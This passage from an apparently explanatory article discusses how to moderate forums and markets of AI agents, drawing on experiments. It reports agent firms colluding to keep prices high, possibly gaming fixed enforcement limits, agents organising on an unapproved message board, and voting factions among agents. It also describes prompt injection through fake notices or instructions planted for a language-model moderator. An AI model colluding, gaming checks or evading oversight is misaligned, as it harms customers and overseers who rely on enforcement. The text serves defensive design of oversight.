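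It is also unclear how much of the improvement under enforcement came from the penalties. The notices included advice to diversify across products, which directly lowers the collusion score. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the advice from that of the fines. The threat of penalties alone was not enough, since the software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and warned or penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs.

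The software's triggers included the same two measures that made up the score. A firm that learned to stay just below the limits would look competitive on both, even if it found another way to keep prices high. Total profits were 16% lower than in the market without rules, but fines may account for part of that, so the drop doesn't measure how much customers gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed limits invite this kind of gaming, and plan tests with more firms and with direct communication.

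These results are compatible with the results from humans, because moderators enforced the rules in the r/science notice, while nobody enforced the ban in the market. Nobody seems to have tested the closest equivalent of the r/science setup with agents, in which moderators remove bad comments in every thread but only some threads display the rules. A pinned notice would also create a new risk, since an attacker could write a fake one and agents that had learned to obey notices might follow it.

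The market software had access to every decision because the firms could act only through it. Platform rules apply only to agents that stay on the platform. In July 2026, OpenAI agents organised themselves on a message board that nobody had approved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Who should moderate

The enforcer in the market was ordinary code with fixed limits and no language model, so agents couldn't persuade it to cancel a fine or manipulate it with planted instructions. This makes code the best choice for enforcing rules about things it can count, such as posts per day or identical messages. But code can't reliably judge whether a post is a scam, or tell a planted command from a warning that quotes one.

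A language model moderator can make that distinction much better, but it has to read the attack. An attacker could therefore write instructions to the moderator into the post. The platform can limit the damage by giving the moderator no tools and letting it return only a label, which separate software then acts on.

A panel of several agents may help, but earlier experiments suggest that its votes could be biased. Agents who voted members out of a group formed factions based on the model labels they could see, and agents who could see a running tally tended to favour the early leader. Panel members should therefore judge each post separately, without seeing one another's votes or which model wrote the post. Running them on different models would make it harder for one planted instruction to fool them all. No study found so far has compared such a panel with human moderators on a forum of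 agents.

Human moderators can't read everything that agents post. On the busiest day in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, agents posted 2.2 million comments, so each member of a team the size of r/science's would have had to read about 1,800. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest using automated detection to decide what people should review first.

Reviewing whole accounts would make this more manageable. Ten accounts produced 20.5% of everything the researchers labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. The labels contain many errors, but a person could check a sample from each of these accounts in an afternoon. The account with the most harmful items mostly repeated near-identical comments, so a moderator would need to read only a few of them.
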